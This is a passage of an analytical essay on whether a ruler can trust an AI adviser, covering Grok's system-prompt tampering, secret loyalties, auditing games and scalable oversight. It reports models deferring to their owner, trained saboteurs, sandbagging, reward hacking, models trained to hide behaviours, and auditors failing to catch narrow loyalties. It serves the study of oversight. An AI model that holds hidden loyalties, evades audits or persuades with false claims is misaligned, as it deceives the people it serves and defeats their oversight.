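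Participants who had talked to a slanted chatbot were more likely to adopt its opinions and make decisions that fitted them, even when the chatbot was slanted against their own party. Those who knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. A minister deciding about his own ministry knows far more about the subject than a participant playing mayor for a few minutes, so he might be harder to influence. But a ruler has to decide on dozens of subjects, and he may know no more about many of them than the participants did about theirs.

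Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-known case of somebody rewriting the system prompt of a product already in public use. It answers questions on Musk's social network, X. VentureBeat reported that in February 2025 a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of Grok's instructions, which included an order to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation.

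Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction was real and said the company had removed it once users pointed it out. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed an employee who had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it. He said the employee had come from OpenAI, a rival, and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet."

Babuschkin also said that xAI let anyone see its system prompts. The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025) pointed out that the prompt contained a line saying Grok should never display it. Babuschkin explained that the line was meant to stop Grok from accidentally including the prompt in its answers.

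The second incident was much more obvious. On 14 May 2025, Grok began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions. One user asked about a picture of a dog, another about a baseball player, and both got paragraphs about the killing of white farmers. When users complained, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at The New York Times, documented the behaviour the same day, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

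Two days later xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt in the early hours of 14 May. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had broken internal rules. xAI did not name the person responsible. That person had bypassed the company's process for reviewing such changes, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

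xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could see and comment on each change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review, and a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock.

A short instruction can also have effects that its author didn't intend. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust and said that someone might have manipulated the figure for political reasons. The Decoder suggested that this was a side effect of the altered prompt, which had reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream accounts in general. This is plausible, but the reported wording came from Grok itself, and a chatbot can be wrong about its own instructions.

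Publishing the system prompt doesn't reveal everything that shapes a model's answers. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said it had not changed the prompt. The Decoder suspected further training or some other adjustment on the company's servers. When someone asked Babuschkin to be open about these methods too, he replied, "Good point".

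After xAI released Grok 4 in July, users noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before answering a controversial question. MacRumors reported that Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views. In *Grok*, a post on his weblog, Willison (2025) describes getting the same result on his first attempt, when he asked Grok which side it supported and told it to answer in one word.

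This time nobody found a hidden instruction. The system prompt didn't mention Musk, and it instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) quotes one of the notes Grok displayed while working on an answer: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". Willison's explanation was that Grok had inferred whose opinion to look up from information about who had built it and who owned the company.

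xAI gave much the same account a few days later, in a statement that Willison quotes. When a user asked, "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own. It then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, so that it could agree with the company. xAI changed the prompts to stop this and put the details on GitHub. If the explanation is right, the wording made a great difference, because a question about what the evidence shows would have given Grok less reason to look up its owner.

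An autocrat gains little from an adviser that checks his opinion before answering, though he might like the idea, because he already knows what he thinks. The adviser might also check someone else's opinion, depending on whom it treats as its owner. A model bought from a foreign company might look up the views of that company's chief executive, and a model installed by the interior ministry might defer to the interior minister. This could happen without anyone planning it, but a minister who noticed and kept quiet would have captured the adviser.

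How much control Musk had over Grok depends on whether xAI's account of the first two incidents is true. If it is, employees twice changed what his chatbot told the public within three months, the second time by getting past a review meant to prevent such changes. If it isn't, somebody senior ordered the changes and the company blamed its staff. Outsiders can't tell which. Both changes matched Musk's interests or his publicly stated views, so some people suspect he asked for them. But an employee who wanted to please him might have made the same changes without being asked.

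Musk also had protection that an autocrat would lack, because a very large number of people use Grok, they ask it about everything, and many of them enjoy embarrassing its owner in public. The May instruction was also easy to notice because it affected even answers to questions about dogs. An AI adviser in a palace might have a dozen users, none of whom would post a screenshot. If its system prompt included an instruction to treat the national statistics office as the authority on harvests, the instruction would affect only answers about harvests, and those answers would look normal.

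A changed system prompt leaves a trace, because a well-run system keeps every earlier version. The ruler could ask to read the current prompt, which would take a few minutes. But he would have to trust that it was the prompt the model was using, and the person who printed it might be the person who had changed it.

### What a summary leaves out

RYAN took in 40,000 items and gave the Politburo a single score in a monthly report. A member who read a 45 could not have told whether missiles or currency reserves had pulled the score down, or how sure the KGB was of either. He also could not have seen the underlying assumption that a stronger America would attack.

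American leaders had a similar problem with summaries at the time. In May and August 1984, the US intelligence agencies told President Reagan that they "believe strongly" Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The advisory board, which reviewed hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews, found that the evidence had never justified such certainty. The agencies had explained away facts that didn't fit, and some information never reached the analysts who wrote the estimates. For example, the FBI had noticed Czechoslovak spies searching hard for signs of war, but this never made it into the agencies' analysis.

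In June, between the two estimates, the official responsible for warnings of war wrote a memo that listed many of the worrying facts, and the head of the CIA sent it to the president. The August estimate then repeated the earlier conclusion in almost the same words. The board thought analysts who try to reach one strong conclusion tend to leave out the possibility that they are wrong. It didn't accuse anybody of misleading the president on purpose.

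The board wanted a major estimate to describe each serious possibility, with its probability and the harm that could result from wrongly ruling it out. The grain question shows why the harm matters. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the harvest is large enough to keep exporting. If the ruler exports and the harvest is too small, people starve, which he counts as a loss of 100. If he stops exports unnecessarily, he loses foreign currency, which he counts as a loss of 10. His expected loss is 20 if he exports and 8 if he stops, so he should stop. An aide who writes only that the harvest is probably sufficient is telling the truth, but leads him to keep exporting.

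Language models also leave out doubts of this kind. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models turned limited findings into broader ones, for instance by omitting that a treatment had worked only in a particular group of patients. Three of them, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, did this in 26% to 73% of cases, even though the researchers had asked for accuracy.

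Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models' summaries with human-written ones, and the odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although all ten date from 2025 or earlier and later models may be better. These results don't show that the autocrat should go back to the aide, because the people who wrote the study's human summaries had no stake in the findings, while an aide who works for the trade ministry may have a strong preference about which doubts to drop.

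A summary can also hide where a claim came from. Waight and colleagues worry that language models launder official rhetoric by repeating a government's claims without attribution. If a governor's office says the harvest is excellent, a ruler knows to allow for the governor's interest in saying so. The same claim carries more weight in the AI adviser's answer, and more still when an aide puts it in a one-page note that begins "The analysis finds".

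If the model's full answer was kept, comparing it with an aide's summary shows what he cut. It is harder to show why he cut a warning, since a one-page limit forces him to leave something out. Most rulers wouldn't make the comparison anyway, because they employ the aide so they don't have to read the full answer.

A ruler who types his own questions and reads every page of the AI adviser's answer prevents the aide from distorting either, but he still relies on a summary, because those four pages condense perhaps a thousand documents. If the model has shortened "sufficient in the six provinces we surveyed" to "sufficient", he will find the mistake only by opening the survey himself.

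## Can engineers train a secret loyalty into the adviser, and can auditors find it?

An engineer who can fine-tune the AI adviser could also train it to favour someone other than the ruler. The ruler could then get biased advice even if he typed his own questions, approved every document and read every page.

Joe Kwon and his co-authors call this a secret loyalty in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026). A model has one when somebody has deliberately made it advance a particular person's or group's interests and hasn't told the people who run, audit or use it. Grok's searches for Musk's opinions wouldn't count if xAI is right that nobody intended them, and a model's praise for a minister wouldn't count if the model had simply picked it up from state newspapers.

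Secret loyalties differ in how often they are active and how freely the model chooses what to do. At one extreme, the AI adviser might praise the interior minister's budget whenever the ruler asks about it and behave normally the rest of the time. At the other, it would use every conversation to help one faction's candidate for the succession. It might recommend the candidate's allies for army commands, find fault with his rivals' projects, and hold back whenever the ruler seemed suspicious. A loyalty could also be always active but limited to one action, such as adding a kind word about the same minister to every answer.

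A narrow loyalty does less damage but gives an auditor fewer chances to notice it. If it affects one answer in a thousand, an auditor who asks random questions needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it affects answers about the interior minister's budget, an auditor who asks about that budget may need only one question. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by Kwon and co-authors, summarizes work in which researchers trained narrow secret loyalties into research models, and auditors who could only question the models failed to find them.

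### What auditors have found so far

An audit is a search for hidden behaviour in a model, by questioning it or by inspecting its training data or internal workings. Researchers test whether audits work through auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and other people try to find the flaw without knowing what it is.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known game. The hidden flaw was an aim called reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

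Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, later gave the same game to AI agents. In July 2025 its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents.

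Access to the model's internal activity and to its training data was key to winning. The internal activity depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agents could search the training data by meaning. An auditor who can only talk to a model sees its answers only to the questions he thinks to ask. The training data can show him what somebody taught the model, and the internal activity can suggest what to ask about. In one run, an agent guessed from the internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. A ruler who rents a commercial model over the internet may have neither kind of access.

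*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to a real inspection. The team trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work and prepared two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to examine the results, and he sorted all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless ones.

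Without the researcher, the agent would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into a report. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. An audit can therefore fail in the same way as the aide's one-page note on grain, and a ruler who orders one should ask for the worst conversations along with the summary. The test was also fairly easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

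Sheshadri and colleagues made the task harder. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a foreign supplier might want from a ruler's adviser. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

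| What the investigator could use besides ordinary conversation | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A second AI that writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A second AI that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI that gives the model pieces of plain text to continue | 58.0% |

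The attempt to make models more honest backfired. They often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads, much as interrogators who use torture are misled by false confessions.

Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this. But when an investigating AI got the models to write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who claimed to work for Anthropic. The investigator used this clue to identify the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Auditors might detect an adviser trained to reassure only the ruler in the same way, if it invented users who claimed to be him.

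Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The investigator's average success rate was 51% on the easiest group and 22% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A ruler wouldn't know which group his adviser resembled. Even a successful attempt could include nine wrong guesses along with the right one, and he may punish people because of them. None of the tools searched the training data, so the results don't measure how much that would have helped.

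*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on that makes a model report the behaviours it has learned. Researchers train it on other models whose hidden behaviours they already know. With the add-on, the investigator identified hidden behaviours in Sheshadri's models more often than with any earlier tool. But *WaXup* (2026), a follow-up study, found that an add-on trained this way soon memorised the 520 models it was trained on. It may therefore do worse on a loyalty unlike any in those models.

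*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a search for models that deliberately perform worse than they can, and concludes that people are still better than AI agents at detecting them. The search involved only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed.

Audits may also miss behaviour that appears only in real use, because test conversations often look artificial. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, compared an automated auditor's conversations with real ones. The auditor's conversations were judged more realistic in only 4.6% of comparisons, but this rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor system prompts, software tools and code from real use. For an autocrat's adviser, the equivalent material would include the ruler's past questions, which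 he may not want to show auditors if they reveal, for example, his doubts about the army.

### Screening the training data

Alfie Lamerton helped create the narrow loyalties that auditors missed when they questioned the model, and he says that monitoring the training data can detect them. A model's makers can check the data for suspicious content before training. They can also record where each document came from, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend in *AI Integrity*. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) adds that nobody should be able to alter this record, and that a company could save all the data so auditors can search it later.

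Forethought, a research organisation, wrote in January 2026 that auditors who could only question a model would probably catch a secret loyalty. That looks too optimistic, at least for narrow loyalties, given the failures that Kwon and his co-authors described in May. Those failures also strengthen the case for inspecting the data.

A determined government could screen the fine-tuning data by hand. Suppose engineers use 6,000 sample answers to teach the AI adviser to write state papers. An official who spent two minutes on each would need 200 hours, or about five working weeks. If 1% of the samples unfairly favoured one minister, a random selection of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But nobody could read all of the pretraining text. Banerjee and Aarne warn that checking a selection becomes less useful as the collection grows, because a small amount of tampered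 text can affect a large model.

The official also has to recognise a bad training example. Lamerton's models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions in favour of a politician, and examples of that sort ought to stand out, but a paragraph praising the interior minister's budget might look like any other state paper. Kwon and colleagues add that even harmless-looking data can sometimes pass a tendency on to a model, so reading the text isn't enough. A record of who supplied each file can lead investigators to a person even when the file looks innocent.

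Neither screening nor an audit protects the ruler if somebody later replaces the model. Forethought suspected that the leading AI companies could not yet reliably prevent such a swap. In a small palace office, the engineer who shows the model to the auditors may also install it afterwards.

### Banerjee's case that secret loyalties are easier to stop

Dave Banerjee, a researcher who works on protecting AI systems from tampering, argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model develops aims that nobody chose. His main reason is that every secret loyalty has a human culprit and a beneficiary, and defenders can look for both. He doesn't claim defending against them is easy, and he isn't confident that AI companies have the necessary safeguards.

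A secret loyalty has few plausible beneficiaries, so auditors can test for loyalty to each of them by name. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority names for the leading AI companies' models, mostly senior officials and company executives, or 500 to 2,000 people if he includes everyone with access to the training systems. To test for loyalty to the interior minister, auditors could submit the same budget several times, changing only the name of the minister who proposed it, and compare the adviser's verdicts.

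A palace might have no more than 25 plausible beneficiaries, including ministers, generals, possible heirs and the model's supplier. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting a loyalty, there is a 72% chance that testing all 25 names will implicate at least one innocent person. A company would repeat the test, but a frightened autocrat might not wait for a second result. The adviser may also prefer one prince simply because it learned from admiring newspaper coverage of him. Kwon and his co-authors expect the same difficulty when researchers inspect a model's internal activity, because signs of loyalty to someone may be hard to tell apart from ordinary knowledge about him.

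Somebody also has to choose which names to test. If the auditors answer to the security chief, they're unlikely to test whether the adviser is loyal to him. AKSHI created Diella and also supervises it, which carries a similar risk. An auditor could run 24 honest tests, skip the one for loyalty to his own superiors, and truthfully report that he found nothing.

Banerjee also argues that a human must give the order to install a secret loyalty. He expects future attackers to have AI systems do the technical work, so the attackers will have to explain in fairly plain language what they want. Defenders can then read people's messages to the AI instead of trying to follow everything a very capable AI does.

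This will help less where an engineer acts alone, or where a minister privately tells him to do it. An autocracy may watch its engineers more closely than a company would, which should help the ruler, but the reports go to the security service, whose head is among those most likely to benefit from a secret loyalty. The order may also look legitimate. "Make sure the adviser shows proper respect for the crown prince" could be court etiquette or the start of a campaign for the succession, and the engineer may not know which.

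Banerjee also argues that one discovery can end the threat from a particular culprit. A company that traces a loyalty to a researcher can dismiss him, have him prosecuted and retrain the model with more confidence. Catching one misaligned model doesn't help as much, because the same training process may produce another. Banerjee admits that a foreign state with people inside the company is harder to get rid of than a single employee.

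An autocrat can punish whoever trains in a secret loyalty far more severely than a company can, so the threat should deter more people, but the culprit is hard to identify. If auditors find a loyalty to the interior minister, the minister may not have ordered it. An engineer might have added it in the hope of pleasing him, or a rival might have had it planted for auditors to find, much as Sejanus's agents tried to make Agrippina look like a traitor. An official who discovers a loyalty to his own minister also has good reason to keep quiet, since the ruler may assume that the whole ministry was involved.

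Two of Banerjee's other suggestions need people or products from outside the palace. The first is to compare models from different companies, which may expose a loyalty because one in a single company's model probably won't be in another's. The second is for defenders to install loyalties in their own models and study the traces, as researchers did with practice models for the introspection add-on. The second requires skilled engineers, and if the ruler has only a few, they will be the ones he is trying to check.

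### When loyalty to the ruler is an official requirement

Most autocrats would want their AI adviser to be loyal to them and might put that in writing. Kwon and his co-authors treat documented loyalty separately from secret loyalty because people can see it and argue about it. Researchers are already working on open loyalty. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training AI agents to protect the person they act for by withholding information that an opponent could exploit. The agents still have to finish the task and reach correct decisions, so refusing to answer doesn't count as loyalty.

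An official loyalty makes a secret one harder to find. Kwon and his co-authors suggest looking for signs that a model gives one person special weight when it decides what to do. Auditors would find such signs in an autocrat's adviser because it is meant to favour the ruler. Its training data might contain thousands of examples that favour him by name, so favouritism alone would no longer be a warning sign. The auditors could still compare how the adviser treats different ministers.

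Auditors would also have to ask whom the adviser obeys when the ruler is absent. An instruction to follow his household's wishes during an illness sounds loyal, but it could let whichever son controls the sickroom direct the adviser. If the instruction is in an approved document, it isn't secret, though the ruler may not have considered its consequences.

A ruler might himself order engineers to build a secret loyalty to him into the system his ministers use. That would fit Kwon's definition, since the users wouldn't know about it, but it wouldn't be capture. It would also give his engineers practice at installing secret loyalties.

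### Broad loyalties remain undemonstrated

Nobody has publicly shown a broad, lasting secret loyalty in any of the most capable AI models. Kwon and his co-authors call it an open question whether anyone can build one with current methods. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in 2026 that AI models still lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to scheme on someone's behalf, but might soon acquire them. In their research programme, Lamerton and Kwon likewise treat catastrophic secret loyalties as something to prepare for.

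The model that favoured Russia is a partial step in that direction, because its preference covered a whole area of policy instead of a single question. But it was a modest, openly available model, and its preference took the form of slanted answers. The experiment did not require it to plan on Russia's behalf or wait for a good moment to act.

To last, a secret loyalty would also have to survive further training. Kwon and his co-authors cite earlier experiments in which hidden behaviour persisted after safety training. But if the ruler replaces the adviser with a new model from the supplier, any loyalty that his own engineers added to the old one is gone. They would have to install it again, which would give auditors another chance to catch them. Banerjee worries most that AI systems will eventually train their own successors, because a disloyal one could then pass on its secret loyalty without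 further help from whoever installed it.

An ambitious official may not need anything so advanced. If the trade minister only wants grain exports to continue, a loyalty that affects just the adviser's answers about the harvest would be enough, and researchers have already trained loyalties this narrow into models.

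## Can a ruler check advice that is better than his own judgement?

An official who trains the AI adviser to be loyal to himself gains most on questions where the ruler can't tell good advice from bad. These questions will become more common as the adviser improves, because a ruler who knows less than his adviser needs help to see its mistakes, even if nobody has tampered with it. How much help he needs depends on the subject. He can check some advice by inspecting it and some by waiting a few months to see how it turns out, but he can hardly check other advice at all.

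Mathematical proofs are the easiest kind of advice to check. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the report is right, a person can know that the proof holds without following the argument. He only has to check that it proves the theorem he asked about.

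A budget is easier to follow than a proof, but it depends on figures that come from outside the budget. Suppose the AI adviser writes that the country harvested 100 million tons of grain, that people will eat 80 million, that farmers need 8 million for seed and that 5 million will rot. The ruler can do the subtraction himself and see that 7 million tons are left for export. If the real harvest was 90 million tons, his subtraction is still correct, but the country is 3 million tons short.

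A ruler can check a forecast that bread prices will rise by a tenth within three months by waiting to see if they do. Waiting will tell him very little about whether he should have started a war. If he wins, he won't learn whether he could have got the same province by negotiating, and if he stays at peace, he won't learn how the war would have gone. Advice on choosing an heir is even harder for him to check, because he will normally be dead before anyone can judge the choice.

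| Advice | How the ruler can check it | What he still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | A computer tests every step | That the theorem is the one he wanted |
| A grain budget | He redoes the sum | The harvest figures |
| A three-month forecast | He waits and compares it with events | Whoever records the events |
| Starting a war | He sees one outcome, perhaps years later | Any account of what would have happened otherwise |
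| Naming an heir | He can't, in his lifetime | Nearly everything |

### How good is AI advice when events can score it?

The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, squares the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave a strike an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. With a few hundred scores, a ruler can tell a good forecaster from a bad one without understanding how either makes predictions.

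By this measure, AI advice is now very good. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to score better than the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

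On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* also reports that human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week to make one forecast. FutureSearch, an AI company, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, so a ruler could afford to have hundreds of forecasts made and scored.

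In another contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points a question, a lead that chance could easily explain (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the institute's human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute admits that its comparison grows less reliable with time. Wilson's comparison avoids this problem because the professionals competed against the AIs in the same season, and it also found a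 tiny gap.

A more serious objection for a ruler is that the AIs may be copying prediction-market prices. When the institute showed these prices to an earlier model, GPT-4.5, its forecasts matched them almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. Dominus (2026) calculated in a pseudonymous forum post, *The Copier Line*, that 442 ForecastBench entrants had done worse than the market price they were given and that none, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it. Nobody runs a public market on whether an autocrat's brother will rebel, so his adviser would have no price to copy.

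A ruler also needs to know what will happen if he does one thing instead of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on such conditional forecasts, around late 2025, they did much worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think AIs are still behind the best human forecasters.

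Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a ruler. Suppose he usually exports grain after good harvests, when people have plenty to eat and seldom riot. An adviser could then correctly forecast fewer riots if he exports, even though exporting doesn't prevent riots. To find out what exports do, the adviser would have to compare years with equally good harvests. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game and change a single decision, which a ruler can't do with a real country.

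Nobody has properly tested AI forecasts that look years ahead, because good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, told the newspaper he thinks people still have an edge there. Short-range skill should carry over in part, since an adviser that predicts next month's grain prices well can probably predict something about next year's. But wars and successions take years and depend on the ruler's own choices, and AI skill is least certain in forecasts with either of these features.

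### Why a convincing answer proves little

When events can't settle a question, a ruler is likely to judge the advice by whether it convinces him. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives him good reason to distrust that feeling. In four experiments, AIs and people tried to persuade 6,923 listeners in 18,978 text conversations. In most of these, the listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be an AI or a person.

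The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the subjects, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved listeners 8.3 points further towards the proposal than a chat about a neutral topic. The AIs moved listeners another 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still lost to the AIs by 4.1 points.

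The AIs lost their lead only when the researchers limited them to messages of about 50 words and made them wait about a minute and a half before each reply. Without those limits, the AIs' messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. The AIs made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits, and the number of claims correlated closely with how much listeners changed their views.

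Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well. The share of false claims also had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

A ruler's feeling of being convinced is useful evidence only if bad advice usually fails to convince him. Suppose half of an adviser's recommendations are sound, and the ruler finds 90% of the sound ones convincing but only 30% of the unsound ones. A recommendation that convinces him then has a 75% chance of being sound. If a more persuasive adviser, whose recommendations are also sound half the time, convinces him with 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones, that chance falls to 54%, barely above the 50% he would get by accepting every recommendation.

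The listeners in these experiments were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a ruler who has spent twenty years listening to flatterers may be harder to persuade. The AIs' advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller with listeners who knew more about the subject. The researchers had also instructed the AIs to persuade. A ruler wouldn't knowingly give his adviser that instruction, but an operator could add it with one line in the system prompt.

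A ruler might protect himself by waiting before he acts on the advice. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The study doesn't show how much it fades in a week, a more realistic delay before a war. He could also insist on short answers, since these took away the AIs' advantage, but then he would lose the warnings that an aide or a model tends to cut first.

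### The arithmetic of spot checks

The ruler could have experts check a random sample of the adviser's answers instead of relying on his own impressions. Suppose operators have tampered with 5% of the answers and the experts always recognise tampering. Each check then has a 95% chance of landing on an untampered answer, so the chance that n checks all miss is 0.95^n. This falls just below 5% after 59 checks, which gives the ruler a 95% chance of catching at least one tampered answer. If the operators have tampered with only 1% of answers, he needs 299 checks. Dividing 3 by the share of tampered answers gives roughly the number of checks he needs.

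A few experts could check 299 answers in a month or two, but for much of the advice a ruler cares about, the checker won't always recognise tampering. If the checker spots it only one time in five, a tampering rate of 5% is as hard to catch as a rate of 1% would be if he spotted it every time, so the ruler again needs 299 checks. At one time in fifty, the ruler needs about 3,000 checks, and if the checker never spots tampering, no number is enough.

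A ruler who is bad at spotting tampering will also accuse honest people. Suppose 5% of the answers he checks have been tampered with, and he recognises one tampered answer in five but mistakes one honest answer in twenty for a tampered one. In 299 checks, he should raise about 3 genuine alarms and 14 false ones. If he arrests an engineer after every alarm, he will mostly arrest the wrong people.

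Random checks work badly if the operators tamper with only a few chosen answers. Suppose the ruler asks 2,000 questions a year, and the operators alter only the answers to the two that bear on whether to invade a neighbour. If he checks 59 answers at random, he has about a 6% chance of including at least one of those two. To get a 95% chance, he would have to check 1,553.

The ruler could check every answer about the invasion instead of relying on chance. That would include any tampered answers, but on a subject like an invasion the checker may be unable to tell them from honest ones. Searching the model's training data won't help either, because it doesn't contain a sentence that a secretary adds to one question. The operators need to succeed only once, because the ruler can't take back an invasion.

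### Can two AIs expose each other's mistakes?

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to help a less capable judge evaluate the work of a more capable system. One of these methods is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed for AI in 2018.

In a debate about grain, one AI would argue for exports and another against them, each trying to win over the ruler. If the first cites a report to claim that reserves will last nine months, the second can point to a page in that report which says that a third of them have rotted. The ruler can check what the page says without knowing anything about grain storage. Supporters of debate hope that a lie is generally harder to defend than to expose.

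A ruler with a single AI adviser is in a worse position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is much like a judge in "consultancy", which researchers compare with debate. In consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer, and a less informed judge can question him.

In 2023, Michael and colleagues compared debate with advice from a single adviser. The debaters and advisers had read a story, and judges who could see only the passages quoted to them had to choose between two answers to a question about it. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser, who was told to defend the wrong answer in half of the cases. Many of their mistakes with a single adviser happened because the adviser had obscured the passages that mattered. In 2024, Khan and colleagues ran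 a similar test with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. AI judges weaker than the debaters were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

Oversight succeeds less often as the gap between judge and system widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, in which debate did best but every method got worse as the overseen system became stronger. The study measured the gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91% against his opponent. At that gap, even with a chain of AIs in which each one checks a somewhat stronger one, the researchers estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time with debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other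 games, which included finding deliberate flaws in computer code.

Newer experiments conflict on whether debate helps weaker AIs judge answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* supports using debate to help a weaker AI score a stronger one's answers. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) found that debate improved people's judgements and not those of weaker AIs. That study used the same debater throughout and measured what each judge knew about the subject beforehand, to separate what judges learned from what they already knew. The two studies set their judges different tasks, which may explain part of the conflict. If the second result holds up, a ruler should listen to the debates himself and not leave the judging to a weaker AI.

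*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having two AIs work through their disagreement step by step instead of each trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest AI judges' results by 6.3% on average but made two stronger groups of judges 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper suggests that weak judges find an agreed answer easier to verify, while strong ones learn from the conflict. The comparison used only one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the results may not hold for others. A ruler also faces the risk that two AIs fine-tuned by the same engineer may agree on whatever the engineer wanted.

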